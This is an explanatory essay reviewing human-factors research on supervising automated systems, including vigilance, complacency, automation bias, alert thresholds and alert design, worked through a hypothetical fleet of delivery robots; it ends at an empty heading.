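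In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) studied people supervising a system that needed input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted for an average of about 44 per cent of the time, though this varied widely between them. Even so, low workload did not necessarily harm performance. Some participants did better than people in an earlier study with a moderate workload, and some did worse.

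The best performer was distracted for only 10 per cent of the time. The second-best scored almost as well while distracted for about 45 per cent of the time, according to *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, though another account of the experiment gives the figure as nearly a third. This participant looked away and back in a regular cycle, often enough to help the automation when needed.

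Mkrtchyan and colleagues wondered whether a machine could prompt other people to do the same. Nine MIT students each supervised four vehicles in two four-hour sessions, one with chimes and one without. The chimes sounded like a doorbell and came more often at some times than at others, in a repeating cycle. Unlike a fault alert, they carried no information about the vehicles. Participants sat in groups of three and could talk, eat, read or use a laptop.

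There were only six targets to find in four hours, and the required tasks took up 2.1 per cent of the time, or about five minutes. Participants were busy for 14.6 per cent of the time, or about 35 minutes, partly because they gave the system unnecessary instructions, such as a new area to search. They were distracted for 12 per cent of the time, far less than Hart's participants.

Average scores were slightly lower with the chimes, though the difference was not statistically significant, and some participants didn't see why they needed the chimes when they were already paying attention. Mkrtchyan and colleagues found some encouragement in the most distracted participant, who scored above the group average with the chimes and below it without them. But his own score was lower with the chimes, and because that session was his first, practice may account for some of the difference. One person's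 results can't separate the effect of the chimes from the effect of practice.

Nine participants are also too few to show that chimes don't work. With so few people, the comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if it is very large, about one standard deviation of the differences between people's two scores. Smaller benefits would usually be missed. Judging by their questionnaire answers, the volunteers were also unusually resistant to boredom, and they could win a $250 prize.

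Hart's second-best performer looked away for much of a quiet shift and still did well in the simulation. This doesn't show that looking away helped, because the participant may have been good at the task or lucky in when the targets appeared. The simulation is also limited evidence about urgent failures. An operator who looks at the screen late loses points if a target is waiting, but the consequences could be far worse if a robot has stopped on a level crossing.

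Both studies probably also understate inattention. Mkrtchyan and colleagues judged attention from video and counted people as distracted only if they were not in a position to see the screen, so someone who faced the screen while thinking about something else counted as attentive.

### When failures are rare

A supervisor can miss a larger share of failures simply because they are rare, even when she isn't tired. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds. People had to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger than the others, and such rows made up between 2 and 36 per cent of the total. When these rows were rarer, people missed a larger share of them but also made fewer false alarms.

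This can be a reasonable response to the odds. Suppose that a robot hesitates at a kerb in a way that is ten times as common before a failed crossing as before a safe one. If 40 crossings in 1,000 go wrong, the odds of failure before she sees the hesitation are 1 to 24. Seeing it raises them to 10 to 24, a probability of 29 per cent. If better software cuts the failures to 4 in 1,000, the same hesitation means trouble only 4 per cent of the time. A supervisor who steps in whenever the probability exceeds a quarter will act in the first case and leave the robot alone in the second. (Trust in reliable robots can also lead her to look less often, which is a separate problem.)

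A lower detection rate doesn't necessarily mean more accidents. If she caught 80 per cent of the 40 failures, she missed 8, whereas she misses between 2 and 3 if she catches only 40 per cent of the 4. Pedestrians are safer, but the employer is now paying her to watch 1,000 crossings to catch one or two failures, and she gives pedestrians little protection against the failures that remain.

Expectations may also explain part of the vigilance decrement. Teichner notes that experimenters usually give people a short practice session in which signals are far more frequent than in the real test. Participants therefore start out expecting too many. Craig analysed 30 studies in 1978 and found strong support for the idea that people gradually lower their reporting rate to match the true signal rate. If this is right, an experienced supervisor who knows how rare failures are might show little decline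 during a shift, because she starts at the low reporting rate that laboratory participants reach at the end.

### Shorter watches, breaks and rotation

Shortening a watch avoids the worst of the decline in detection, whatever its cause, but only if the watch is very short. The National Academies chapter reports that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes and that at least half of it comes in the first 15. If so, cutting a four-hour watch to two hours would barely improve average detection. Half-hour watches separated by half-hour rests would help more, but would require two people per screen. Each change of watch also brings in someone who hasn't been following the robots, and Bainbridge saw the same weakness in operators who must take over at short notice.

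Mackworth's half-hour break gave the clearest benefit of any remedy, a full recovery. Much shorter pauses can also work. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1958 experiment in which Jenkins asked people to watch a clock like Mackworth's and press a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they detected fewer signals and responded to the light more slowly over time. A 30-second pause every five minutes markedly reduced both effects. But a delivery robot at walking pace covers about 40 metres in 30 seconds, so somebody else has to watch during the pause, or the robots have to be somewhere they can safely go unwatched.

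Rotation replaces rest breaks with other work, such as answering customers or planning tomorrow's routes. It costs less than idle time, although each person must learn several jobs and every switch requires a handover. Most of the evidence for it comes from experiments on breaks. Mackworth's and Jenkins's results don't show whether a supervisor recovers while doing something else, and competing theories predict different outcomes. If she is bored, almost any change should help, but if watching has exhausted her, half an hour of checking camera footage for another department may not refresh her. An employer who wants to rely on rotation should therefore test the particular pair of jobs.

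### More to do during the watch

Giving a supervisor a second task while she watches might keep her alert but divert some of her attention. In one of Mackworth's conditions, participants had a very light second task, waiting for a telephone message while they watched the clock for two hours. Shalev reports that the waiting lowered their performance overall. When the message came after an hour, encouraging them to try harder, detection rose sharply. The rise might have come from the encouragement or just from the interruption. In another condition, Mackworth warned people to be especially alert while a simulated aircraft crossed a danger zone, but the warning made no difference.

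Extra work that belongs to the main job seems safer than a distraction. Mkrtchyan's participants made such work for themselves by changing search areas without being asked. This kept them in contact with the vehicles, but the study doesn't establish whether it improved their scores. A supervisor of delivery robots might similarly check each robot's next three crossings on a map. This would give her a reason to look at robots that haven't requested help, though it would take her eyes off the others.

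Employers can also insert *test events*, which are staged failures that the supervisor has to detect. These make failures seem more common, so she acts on weaker evidence, and they let the employer give her feedback on how many she caught. Both effects have some support. Baddeley and Colquhoun's participants caught a larger share of signals when signals were common, and Mackworth found that feedback could reduce or even eliminate the decrement. According to the National Academies chapter, people who train with frequent signals later do better than people who trained with rare ones, even when signals become rare. Employers might therefore get some of the benefit from simulator training before the shift, without staging failures during it.

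The rarer real failures are, the more staged ones an employer would have to add. Raising the apparent rate from 4 to 40 failures per 1,000 crossings would take about 37 staged failures, or about nine for every real one. False alarms would rise along with detections, and each one stops a robot that was working properly. A staged failure could also occupy the supervisor just as a real one begins. If she can tell which failures are staged, she may learn to expect only those. The experiments on signal rates don't show whether this would happen, because they used discs and tones that participants had no reason to sort into real and fake.

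### Choosing people who can watch

Hart's participants differed so much that choosing the right people looks promising. An employer that could find more people like the best performer, who was distracted only 10 per cent of the time, might not need to redesign the job. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* lists stress, motivation and a tendency to mind-wander among the reasons some people's vigilance declines more than others'.

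No questionnaire in the MIT studies identified these people. Mkrtchyan and colleagues measured proneness to boredom and found no significant correlation with performance; the best and worst performers had the same score. Conscientiousness was only marginally related to performance, and only in the session without chimes. With nine people, a correlation must reach about 0.7 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a useful predictor. Screening on such weak evidence would turn away capable applicants for little or no gain.

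A trial shift would directly test an applicant's ability to stay attentive, but it costs hours of wages and may make the applicant seem more attentive than they would be later. Mkrtchyan's participants gave the screen less undivided attention in their second session than in their first. Several said they now knew the system and no longer felt they had to watch it so closely.

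## Why reliable robots are checked less

Some of the MIT participants relaxed because the system had become familiar. This problem, called *complacency*, is separate from the vigilance decrement. It means checking automation less than its risk of failure warrants, usually after it has proved reliable. Complacency depends on how the supervisor has seen the machine behave and on what else she has to do, so it can occur even at the start of a shift, when she is fresh and a rest break would not help.

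### Steady and varying reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

Twenty-four adults did three tasks at once on a simulated flight display. They kept a moving symbol centred with a joystick, managed fuel levels and oversaw four gauges. Software monitored the gauges and corrected most malfunctions, and participants had ten seconds to catch each one it missed. The researchers told participants that the software was not completely reliable, but also told them to concentrate on the other two tasks.

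The gauges malfunctioned 16 times in every ten-minute block. In one group, the software caught the same number of malfunctions in every block, 14 for half the group and 9 for the other half. In the second group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block.

In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the malfunctions missed by the software they caught. In every later block, the group with varying reliability did better. Its detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the steady-reliability group's stayed low. After 100 minutes, spread over four sessions, the researchers switched the software off. The steady-reliability group then improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the varying-reliability group.

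Both groups watched for the same time and had the same average number of failures to catch, so neither time on watch nor the rarity of failures explains the gap. The effect also appeared only when people had other work to do. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people whose only task was watching the gauges caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was. A supervisor who also answers customers' calls is therefore more prone to complacency than one who only watches robots.

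Within the steady group, it made no significant difference whether the software missed two malfunctions per block or seven. This doesn't fit the usual summary that people stop checking machines that work well. The subgroups were small, so the study could have missed a real difference, but consistency seems to have mattered more than quality. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the work of the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and keep that view as long as the device behaves the same way. If so, a mediocre robot with a consistent record could also make its supervisor less vigilant.

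### How much checking is enough?

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained complacency as a shift of attention, in which a person with several tasks attends less to the automated one and more to those that seem to need it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes how this shift grows. Each time the automation is right, the person trusts it a little more and checks it a little less. Usually nothing bad follows, which encourages her to check even less. A failure lowers her trust and makes her check more, and its effect is much stronger than that of a success.

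Attention is limited, so supervisors may be using it well when they check a reliable robot less often. The participants with the gauges had even been told to concentrate on other things. Calling a supervisor complacent requires knowing how often she should check.

For the twelve delivery robots, a rough answer takes only a few (invented) numbers. Suppose each robot fails without raising an alert once in 30 hours, or 1,800 minutes, on average. Looking at one robot takes six seconds, or 0.1 minutes, and always reveals a failure. The employer judges that a minute of undetected failure costs as much as ten minutes of the supervisor's attention. If she checks twice as often, she spends twice as long checking but halves the average delay before she finds a failure. The combined cost is lowest when

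time between checks = √(2 × length of a check × time between failures / relative cost of delay).

This gives √(2 × 0.1 × 1,800 / 10), or 6 minutes. Checking all twelve robots that often takes a fifth of her time.

Now suppose better software makes failures four times rarer. The best interval between checks doubles to 12 minutes, so a supervisor is right to check half as often. But if the log shows that she looks at each robot only once every 30 minutes, she is checking too rarely even for the more reliable robots. A failure then goes unnoticed for 15 minutes on average instead of 6, and the combined loss from checking and unnoticed failures is 45 per cent higher than it needs to be.

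She can't learn the right interval from her own experience. With the better software, the whole fleet has one silent failure every ten hours, and if failures occur at random, about 45 per cent of eight-hour shifts will have none. After two or three such shifts she could reasonably conclude that the robots hardly ever fail. The employer has records from many shifts and can tell her the rate. The formula requires someone to put a value on delay, which is uncomfortable if the delay may injure a pedestrian, but employers already do this implicitly whenever they decide on staffing.

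Manzey and colleagues applied a similar standard in the laboratory. They worked out in advance which readings a person needed to confirm a piece of computer advice, then recorded which ones participants opened. Over two hours, participants opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, but kept opening about 93 per cent of the necessary ones. Most of the reduction in checking was therefore efficient, although problems arose when the advice was wrong.

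### Silence and bad advice

*Automation bias* means acting on a machine's advice, or failing to act because it gave none, without adequate checking. It leads to two kinds of error. If robot 9 strays into a cycle lane, a supervisor who leaves it there because the software raised no alert makes an *omission error*. If the software reports a frozen computer and recommends a restart, a supervisor who restarts the robot even though the camera shows it wedged against a bicycle makes a *commission error*.

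The gauge experiment measured omission errors. Manzey and colleagues studied commission errors by asking 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When an alarm came on, they had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Fourteen worked unaided, and 42 had a computer aid that offered a diagnosis. The researchers had trained them for hours to diagnose the faults themselves, warned them that the aid was not perfect, and told them to check its diagnoses.

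The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one. Of the 42 people who had the aid, 18 (43 per cent) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same fault.

Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading needed to see that the aid was wrong. People who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the diagnosis, whereas those who accepted the diagnosis spent as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that those who accepted it were looking at the readings without taking them in.

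A second experiment, with 88 students, tested this by stopping the simulation straight after the decision and asking people what they had seen. Eleven people had accepted a wrong diagnosis. Six had not completed their checks, and four had completed them but could not correctly report the readings. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been far below normal. Only one person had noticed the contradiction and followed the advice anyway. (Somebody who has just accepted a diagnosis may also reconstruct the readings to fit it, so faulty memory could account for some of these answers.)

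Employers can easily log which camera views a supervisor opened before she approved a detour, but in cases like these the log would show a complete check. The log would also mislead anyone who used the formula above, which assumes that looking at a robot is enough to reveal a failure.

### When automation takes over more of the task

The first of these experiments also compared three versions of the aid. The first version gave only a diagnosis. The second added a list of actions, which participants had to carry out, and the third carried out the actions itself once the participant approved.

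| Aid | Average time to the correct repair order | Average time oxygen was out of range | Accepted the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 28.3 seconds | 143 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 28.5 seconds | 138 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and automatic action after approval | 20.9 seconds | 103 seconds | 5 of 14 |

The third aid gave the best results while it worked. It was no better at diagnosis than the others, so part of the time it saved came from people approving its diagnoses sooner. On the most complex faults, which they could confirm only by trying out a control, they skipped more of the necessary steps. Everyone then worked unaided for the last 40 minutes. People who had carried out the actions themselves had become better at keeping the oxygen in range since the start of the day, while those with the third aid had become slightly worse. No group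 lost the ability to diagnose faults. More automation did not lead more people to accept the wrong diagnosis, but with only 14 people per group, the study could have missed quite a large difference.

Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues that used much the same simulation but had different results. Its aid acted on its own unless the participant vetoed it. People with this aid spent longer checking its diagnoses and coped better when it broke down completely, probably because the veto period had a fixed length and they could not save time by approving quickly. An approval button that stays inactive for a few seconds would be worth testing, since it would remove the same incentive without the risks of a veto.

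Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend a general version of the trade-off, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, in which more automation went with better routine performance (+0.51 on a rank correlation from −1 to +1), but worse manual performance after a breakdown (−0.34) and worse situation awareness (−0.29). A simulated robot-arm experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues, which appears to be one of the 18, fitted the pattern especially well on routine performance and situation awareness.

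These correlations show how consistently results pointed in one direction but give little indication of the size of the harm. The meta-analysis ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly, so a small but significant loss counted as much as a large one. It included an experiment by Manzey and colleagues with a correlation of −0.82 for manual performance after a breakdown, though they call the evidence for that loss weak.

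The meta-analysis also found that the loss was much greater (−0.90) when automation went from describing a situation to choosing or carrying out the response. This figure seems to rest on only two experiments, one of them Manzey and colleagues', so it gives limited support for having software diagnose a robot's problem and leaving the supervisor to decide what to do. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) provides some separate support. In that study, a computer found and identified targets, and pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release a weapon than when the computer made that decision too.

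The main challenge to the degree-of-automation trade-off comes from a study of expert operators. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested crews in a full-scale nuclear control-room simulator. Software helped the crews run test procedures, and the researchers varied how much of the work it did. More automation did not significantly worsen the crews' response to a failure, and their situation awareness improved on the study's own measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the trade-off "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems". They had earlier justified such doubts by arguing that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

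Wickens and colleagues raise five objections to the simulator study. The most important is that a valve in the plant failed while the software kept working, and software that helps people manage faults ought to help when the plant has a fault. The study also did not measure routine performance, and it tested situation awareness by asking operators which readings mattered, not what the readings currently showed. With eight crews in each condition, it may have been too small to detect a difference. Finally, the operators reported feeling more out of touch as automation increased.

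If robot 7 gets stuck and the alert software reports it, the nuclear study is the closer comparison, and extra automation may do no harm. If the software misses the problem, the laboratory results are more relevant. Those results are reason enough to plan for the software to fail, but they are too uncertain to settle how much of the job to automate. Wickens and colleagues also consider it an open question whether the effect is relevant to real work.

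Evidence from drivers, who supervise a single vehicle from inside it, is mixed too. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note that only some earlier studies showed a marked increase in glances away from the road when the automation was on. Glances are also an indirect measure of checking, since the students who accepted bad advice had often looked in the right place.

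### Meeting a failure early

Warning people that automation can fail is evidently not enough, since all of Manzey and colleagues' participants had been warned. Their second experiment tested whether seeing a failure works better. All 88 students used the aid that acted after approval, and for half of them its first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 correct diagnoses over half an hour or 20 over two hours before giving another wrong one.

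| Accepted the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| Early failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

The early failure cut these errors from 20 to 5 per cent. With so few errors, the true reduction could plausibly be between about 3 and 29 percentage points.

It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. Trust dropped sharply after the early failure and took most of the session to recover. In the two-hour groups, people who had seen the failure checked more thoroughly throughout, opening 97 per cent of the necessary readings compared with 92 per cent for the others. But nearly all the reduction in errors came from the half-hour sessions. In the two-hour sessions there were three errors against two, which is no evidence of protection. The experiment can't show whether people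 would still check more carefully the next day, and an employer needs the effect to last for months.

The table also shows no sign that people became more gullible after a longer run of correct advice. Among those who had seen no early failure, fewer accepted the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5. The difference may be due to chance, but it is a reason to doubt that bias simply grows with each correct diagnosis.

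Even so, the remedy is easy to apply. A trainer can have the software misdiagnose a stranded robot during a new supervisor's first simulator session, which puts no pedestrians at risk. Since the effect may fade, it would make sense to repeat the exercise and record whether supervisors catch the error each time.

### Handing a task back

Bainbridge recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift. In another experiment from their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues tested frequent switching between manual and automatic control on the same three flight tasks. Eighteen young adults did all three tasks manually for ten minutes, had one task automated for the next ten, and then took it back for ten more. They went through this cycle four times. Six others did all three tasks manually throughout.

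After taking the task back, participants did not perform significantly worse than they had in the earlier manual period, or than people who had never used the automation. Each automated task had only six people, so only a large loss would have shown up. While a task was automated, participants reported between a quarter and a half of the small deviations the researchers built into it, depending on the task. They reported these only at the end of a block, so they may have noticed others and forgotten them.

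The experiment suggests that ten-minute periods of automation do little harm to manual skill. It did not test whether a period of manual control makes people better at catching failures once the automation is back on, which is the benefit an employer concerned about complacency would want.

The case for manual practice is somewhat stronger as a way to preserve skill. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, two hours with the most automated aid was enough to stop people improving at the actions it performed for them, though their diagnosis kept improving with practice. Manual practice should therefore concentrate on whatever the automation does. A supervisor who still works out why robots stop but no longer steers them should practise steering. She can't safely practise on robot 7 while she is responsible for the other eleven, so she needs either a simulator or a colleague to watch them.

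## What supervisors are shown and when they are alerted

A supervisor steering one of twelve robots will probably learn of trouble with the other eleven only if an alert appears on her screen. First, sensors on the robot, or software that monitors the whole fleet, must detect the fault. The software must then rate the evidence as strong enough for an alert, assign the alert a place in the queue, and show her enough of the scene to make sense of it.

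Suppose robot 9 has drifted into a cycle lane. If its map wrongly marks the lane as pavement, the software detects no fault and doesn't alert the supervisor. She also gets no alert if the software puts the chance of a fault at 30 per cent but alerts her only above 50. If it does alert her but lists robot 9 below two robots waiting at a locked gate, she may attend to it a minute late. And if the alert opens the front camera, she may see smooth tarmac and dismiss the alert, because the cyclists are coming from behind.

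### Watching everything or waiting for alerts

With continuous video, the supervisor sees the street herself, so most of these steps are unnecessary. Supervision by exception requires less of her attention but depends on every step. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) describes both as established ways of supervising robots remotely.

Video becomes hard to follow with surprisingly few robots. In *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, Dahiya, Cai and colleagues asked 39 people to watch recorded video from four or nine wheeled robots moving around a building and report any faults. A faulty robot stopped, circled on the spot or turned from side to side, usually for about 30 seconds. Most people with four robots reported over 70 per cent of the faults. People with nine reported a significantly smaller share, even though each session lasted only a couple of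 minutes and each robot was faulty for nearly a third of the time. Supervisors in real operations work for much longer and see faults much less often.

Simple software could flag a robot that has stopped or is going round in circles, so supervision by exception is clearly better for faults like these. Faults that the robot can't detect are harder to check for. Fleet software can compare each robot's progress with its schedule, which would reveal a robot that is stuck but hasn't detected the problem. But a robot travelling in the cycle lane by mistake may still be on schedule. Catching that error takes a second, independent map or a person who occasionally checks robots that haven't raised an alert.

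### Where to set the alert threshold

Unlike the timed chimes in the MIT experiment, an alert signals that a particular robot may be failing, and it can be wrong.

Suppose that one road crossing in 1,000 goes wrong. The software raises an alert for 95 per cent of the failures and for 5 per cent of the crossings that go well. Over 100,000 crossings, about two years' work for the twelve robots, there are 100 failures, and 95 of them trigger an alert. So do 4,995 of the other 99,900 crossings. The supervisor therefore receives 5,090 alerts, of which only 95, or about 1.9 per cent, are real.

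The designer can require stronger evidence before the software raises an alert. In the table, only this threshold changes, and the detector's ability to distinguish good crossings from bad ones stays the same (d′ is about 3.3).

| Normal crossings that trigger an alert | Failures that trigger an alert | Failures missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 95 | 5 | 4,995 | 1.9 per cent |
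| 0.5 per cent | 76 | 24 | 500 | 13 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 58 | 42 | 100 | 37 per cent |

The loosest threshold may suit a small fleet despite its false alerts. The supervisor of twelve robots would get about 50 of them a week, and if she can dismiss each one in 30 seconds, they would take 25 minutes of her time. A company whose robots make a million crossings a week would need at least ten full-time staff just to dismiss false alerts.

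The right threshold also depends on what the alert is for. Even at the loosest setting, a crossing with an alert is about 19 times as likely to fail as the average crossing, which justifies a glance at the camera but is a poor reason to stop the robot. A designer could use a loose threshold for prompting the supervisor to look and a strict one for stopping the robot automatically.

The absence of an alert is also informative, because at the loosest setting only about one silent crossing in 19,000 goes wrong. A supervisor therefore has good reason to ignore silent robots, and the five missed failures go unseen. If she watched every crossing anyway and caught 70 per cent of failures, roughly what the weaker laboratory participants managed when fresh, she would catch three or four of the five in two years. This assumes that she and the software miss different things. Fog may hide a kerb from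 both of them, but she might recognise at a glance a cycle lane that the software missed. Whether continuous watching is worth paying for depends largely on how many of the software's misses would be obvious to a person.

Moving the threshold can't remove the trade-off. For half of the alerts to be real while the software still caught 95 failures, it could alert on only about one in 1,000 normal crossings. That would take better sensors or software.

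### Too many alerts or too few

Researchers distinguish between *compliance*, which is responding when an alert comes, and *reliance*, which is not checking the raw data when there is no alert. False alarms ought to weaken compliance, so that people respond slowly or not at all. An alarm that seldom misses anything ought to strengthen reliance, so that people stop checking the video. If the alarm starts missing failures, people are likely to check the video again and do worse at their other work.

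In 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students who did a tracking task while an imperfect alarm helped them monitor a system. As expected, missed failures seemed to affect only reliance. False alarms affected both compliance and reliance, and they hurt overall performance more than misses did. This is a reason to think a false alert does more harm than taking up the 30 seconds needed to dismiss it. Whether false alarms are worse than misses in general depends on how much harm a miss does.

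An alert can also seem false because it came early. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Gupta and colleagues in which drivers had less confidence in a skid warning that often came early than in one that came late. Gupta's group suspected that drivers took early warnings as a sign that the system couldn't recognise danger. Robots that often recover by themselves pose the same problem, since many early alerts about them will turn out to be unnecessary. But a late alert may leave the supervisor no time to act.

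Seeing failures may even make people less willing to help. In a study by Moralez and colleagues, also cited by Bahodi and colleagues, 81.3 per cent of people who had not seen a robot fail were willing to help it, compared with 59.4 per cent of those who had seen it make two major errors. An employee who has to answer a robot's requests could still act on this reluctance by leaving them until last.

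### Alerts that replace the map

In their own experiment, Bahodi and colleagues tested how alerts change the way people monitor. They asked 22 people, mostly students, to watch three or six simulated robots following planned paths on a map. Every five seconds, a robot began to veer off at an angle of 15 degrees. Six seconds later, it either returned to its path or stopped, unless the participant had already redirected it. In half of the sessions, an orange warning icon appeared in a list beside the map whenever a robot strayed. In the other half, participants had to notice the deviation on the map. (One participant preferred to watch and never intervened, so the analysis covers 21.)

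Without warnings, people took an average of 1.2 seconds longer to redirect a stray robot when they supervised six robots than when they supervised three. With warnings, the number of robots made almost no difference. Warnings shortened the average response by 2.1 seconds with six robots and 1.0 second with three, which matters because a robot may stop after six seconds. With six robots, warnings also reduced the median number that stopped during a session from two to none. The researchers kept the total number of deviations the same, so people with six robots had more robots to watch but no more deviations to correct.

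In interviews, however, more than half of the participants said that when they had warnings, they used the map mainly to send robots back to their paths and hardly at all to monitor them. One reported losing sight of the other robots while dealing with one warning after another. Bahodi and colleagues therefore advise designers to balance alerts against the supervisor's overview of the scene.

The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers asked people where they looked but did not test what they knew about the other robots. Ignoring the map was also a good strategy in this experiment, because every deviation produced a warning. A harder test would leave out a few warnings and count how many of the deviations without warnings people noticed.

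Five participants suggested putting the warnings on the map. This would draw the supervisor's attention to the right street, where she might also notice that robot 8 is heading for the same obstacle.

### Deciding which robot comes first

When several alerts are open at once, software could decide which robot the supervisor should deal with next. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, tried this in the simulated maze where people with eight robots lost more of them than people with fewer. Part of the problem was that people sent too many robots into the maze towards the end and then spent the last minute trying to get them out.

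The researchers built a simulation from these sessions to search for the best order of priorities in each minute, such as whether to help a robot pick up an object before giving an idle one a new destination. The simulation predicted that people who followed this order would score nearly three points more. Twelve new participants then tried each of three versions of the system. In one they chose robots themselves, in another the software highlighted its recommendations, and in the third it chose for them but let them reject its choice.

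The predicted gain did not appear. Scores did not differ significantly, and the average was lowest when the software chose the robot. This was partly because a computer upgrade had made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the time people needed to find a city on the map from 20 seconds to 15. The researchers could correct for that. But people also spent 1.6 seconds longer on each robot when the software chose it than when they chose it themselves, apparently because they first had to work out what was happening to it. People seem to learn something about a robot's situation while choosing it, but the simulation used the same time for understanding the situation whoever chose.

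Crandall and colleagues conclude that such models should guide supervisors rather than dictate what they do. The scores don't establish this, since highlighting was not significantly better than no advice, and 12 people are too few to rule out a useful benefit. A better reason is that something as trivial as a scroll wheel made the model inaccurate, and supervisors need to be free to ignore a model when it is wrong.

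Participants used that freedom. Their choices matched the software's about 50 per cent of the time without advice and 60 per cent with highlighting. Three-quarters did not think the recommendations were ideal or important, but several said the highlighting had drawn their attention to a robot they might have missed. Eight of the 12 liked highlighting best, and eight liked automatic selection least. Automatic selection frustrated participants most but produced the lowest workload ratings, so an employer who considered only workload would have chosen it.

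Ranking is harder when robots depend on one another. In *Towards Single-Operator Control of Tightly-Coordinated Robot Teams*, Kaminka and Elmaliach point out that one stuck robot in a coordinated team can quickly produce several calls for help, because the others can't continue without it. Most delivery robots work independently, but they can still block one another. If robot 4 jams at the foot of a narrow ramp and robots 5, 6 and 10 stop behind it, the supervisor receives up to four alerts about one problem. If robot 4 hasn't detected that it is stuck, she receives only the three from the working robots, and she could send each of them on a detour while robot 4 stays stuck. Software that groups alerts by place and time would give her a better chance of seeing what they have in common.

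Kaminka and Elmaliach tried showing the relations between robots directly. Operators drove the lead robot dog in a triangle of three while the other two followed by themselves. An extra display showed each robot as a dot, placed by its angle and distance from the leader, so a broken formation appeared as a misshapen triangle. The followers lost track of the leader less often when operators had this display as well as camera video. In an open space, operators did best with the dots and all three cameras, but when they had to steer around an obstacle, they did best with the dots and the leader's camera alone. The researchers suspect that the extra video distracted people on the harder course. These results are averages from eight people, without significance tests, so the difference between the courses may not be reliable.

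They also let the working robots search for a disabled one instead of standing idle. Operators then spotted the disabled robot on camera sooner than when they had to run the search themselves. A supervisor with a queue of requests could benefit even more, because a nearby robot could have its camera on the problem before she opened the alert.

### Interruptions

Alerts interrupt a supervisor's work, as do other parts of the job. In some of Dahiya and colleagues' sessions, a notification called participants away after they had watched the robots for 15 to 40 seconds. They then had to either answer questions about a possibly faulty robot or copy out a short message for a colleague. Neither kind of interruption significantly changed the share of faults participants reported or how quickly they reported them.

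This result is less reassuring than it looks because, when a fault began during an interruption, the researchers started timing the response only when the participant came back. If a robot stalls on a crossing just as its supervisor begins a 20-second message, this measure excludes those 20 seconds, which are the dangerous part. The experiment does suggest that people resumed watching without much loss. Dahiya and colleagues think this may be because the faults were visible in what the robots were doing at that moment, so participants had little to remember. A supervisor who has to recall which of three robots she had already told to wait may find it harder to resume.

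Interruptions raised workload ratings, and the unrelated message raised them more than the questions about a robot did. Participants also rated returning to the robots as about three points harder after the message, on a 20-point scale. The researchers recommend holding back unrelated tasks while someone is monitoring. For example, a question about next week's rota could wait until no robot is crossing a road.

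### Showing a robot's reasons and uncertainty

A supervisor who opens an alert has to decide whether to intervene or let the robot recover on its own. In the Aalborg experiment, 17 of the 21 participants said they tried to redirect stray robots themselves instead of waiting. One participant asked for a display of how likely each robot was to recover without help. A supervisor could then attend to a robot with a 20 per cent chance of recovery before one with a 90 per cent chance.

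Without information about how well the robots perform, people form their own estimates, which can mislead them. Participants rated the robots as more capable when there were six than when there were three, although the same program controlled them. About the same number of deviations was spread over twice as many robots, so each robot strayed about half as often.

In 2016, Mercado, Chen and colleagues, working with the US Army, asked people to choose between two plans that software proposed for a team of uncrewed vehicles. The software recommended the wrong plan in three of every eight missions. People made better choices when the display showed more of the software's reasoning and uncertainty, and neither their workload nor their response time increased.

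Wright, Chen and colleagues found that giving supervisors more information does not always help. Their participants supervised a convoy of vehicles while software suggested route changes. When the software gave its reasons, participants were less likely to accept bad suggestions. When it also gave information that was hard to interpret, such as the age of a report, they became more likely to accept them again. For example, a supervisor of twelve robots who learns that robot 4 took the ramp because the lift is out of order can check the lift. If she also learns that the report about the lift is six hours old, she has to decide what that means while the other eleven robots need her attention.

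Both studies tested how well people judged a recommendation. An explanation can help a supervisor reject bad advice, but it can't help when the software has missed the problem, because there is nothing to explain.

### What draws the eye

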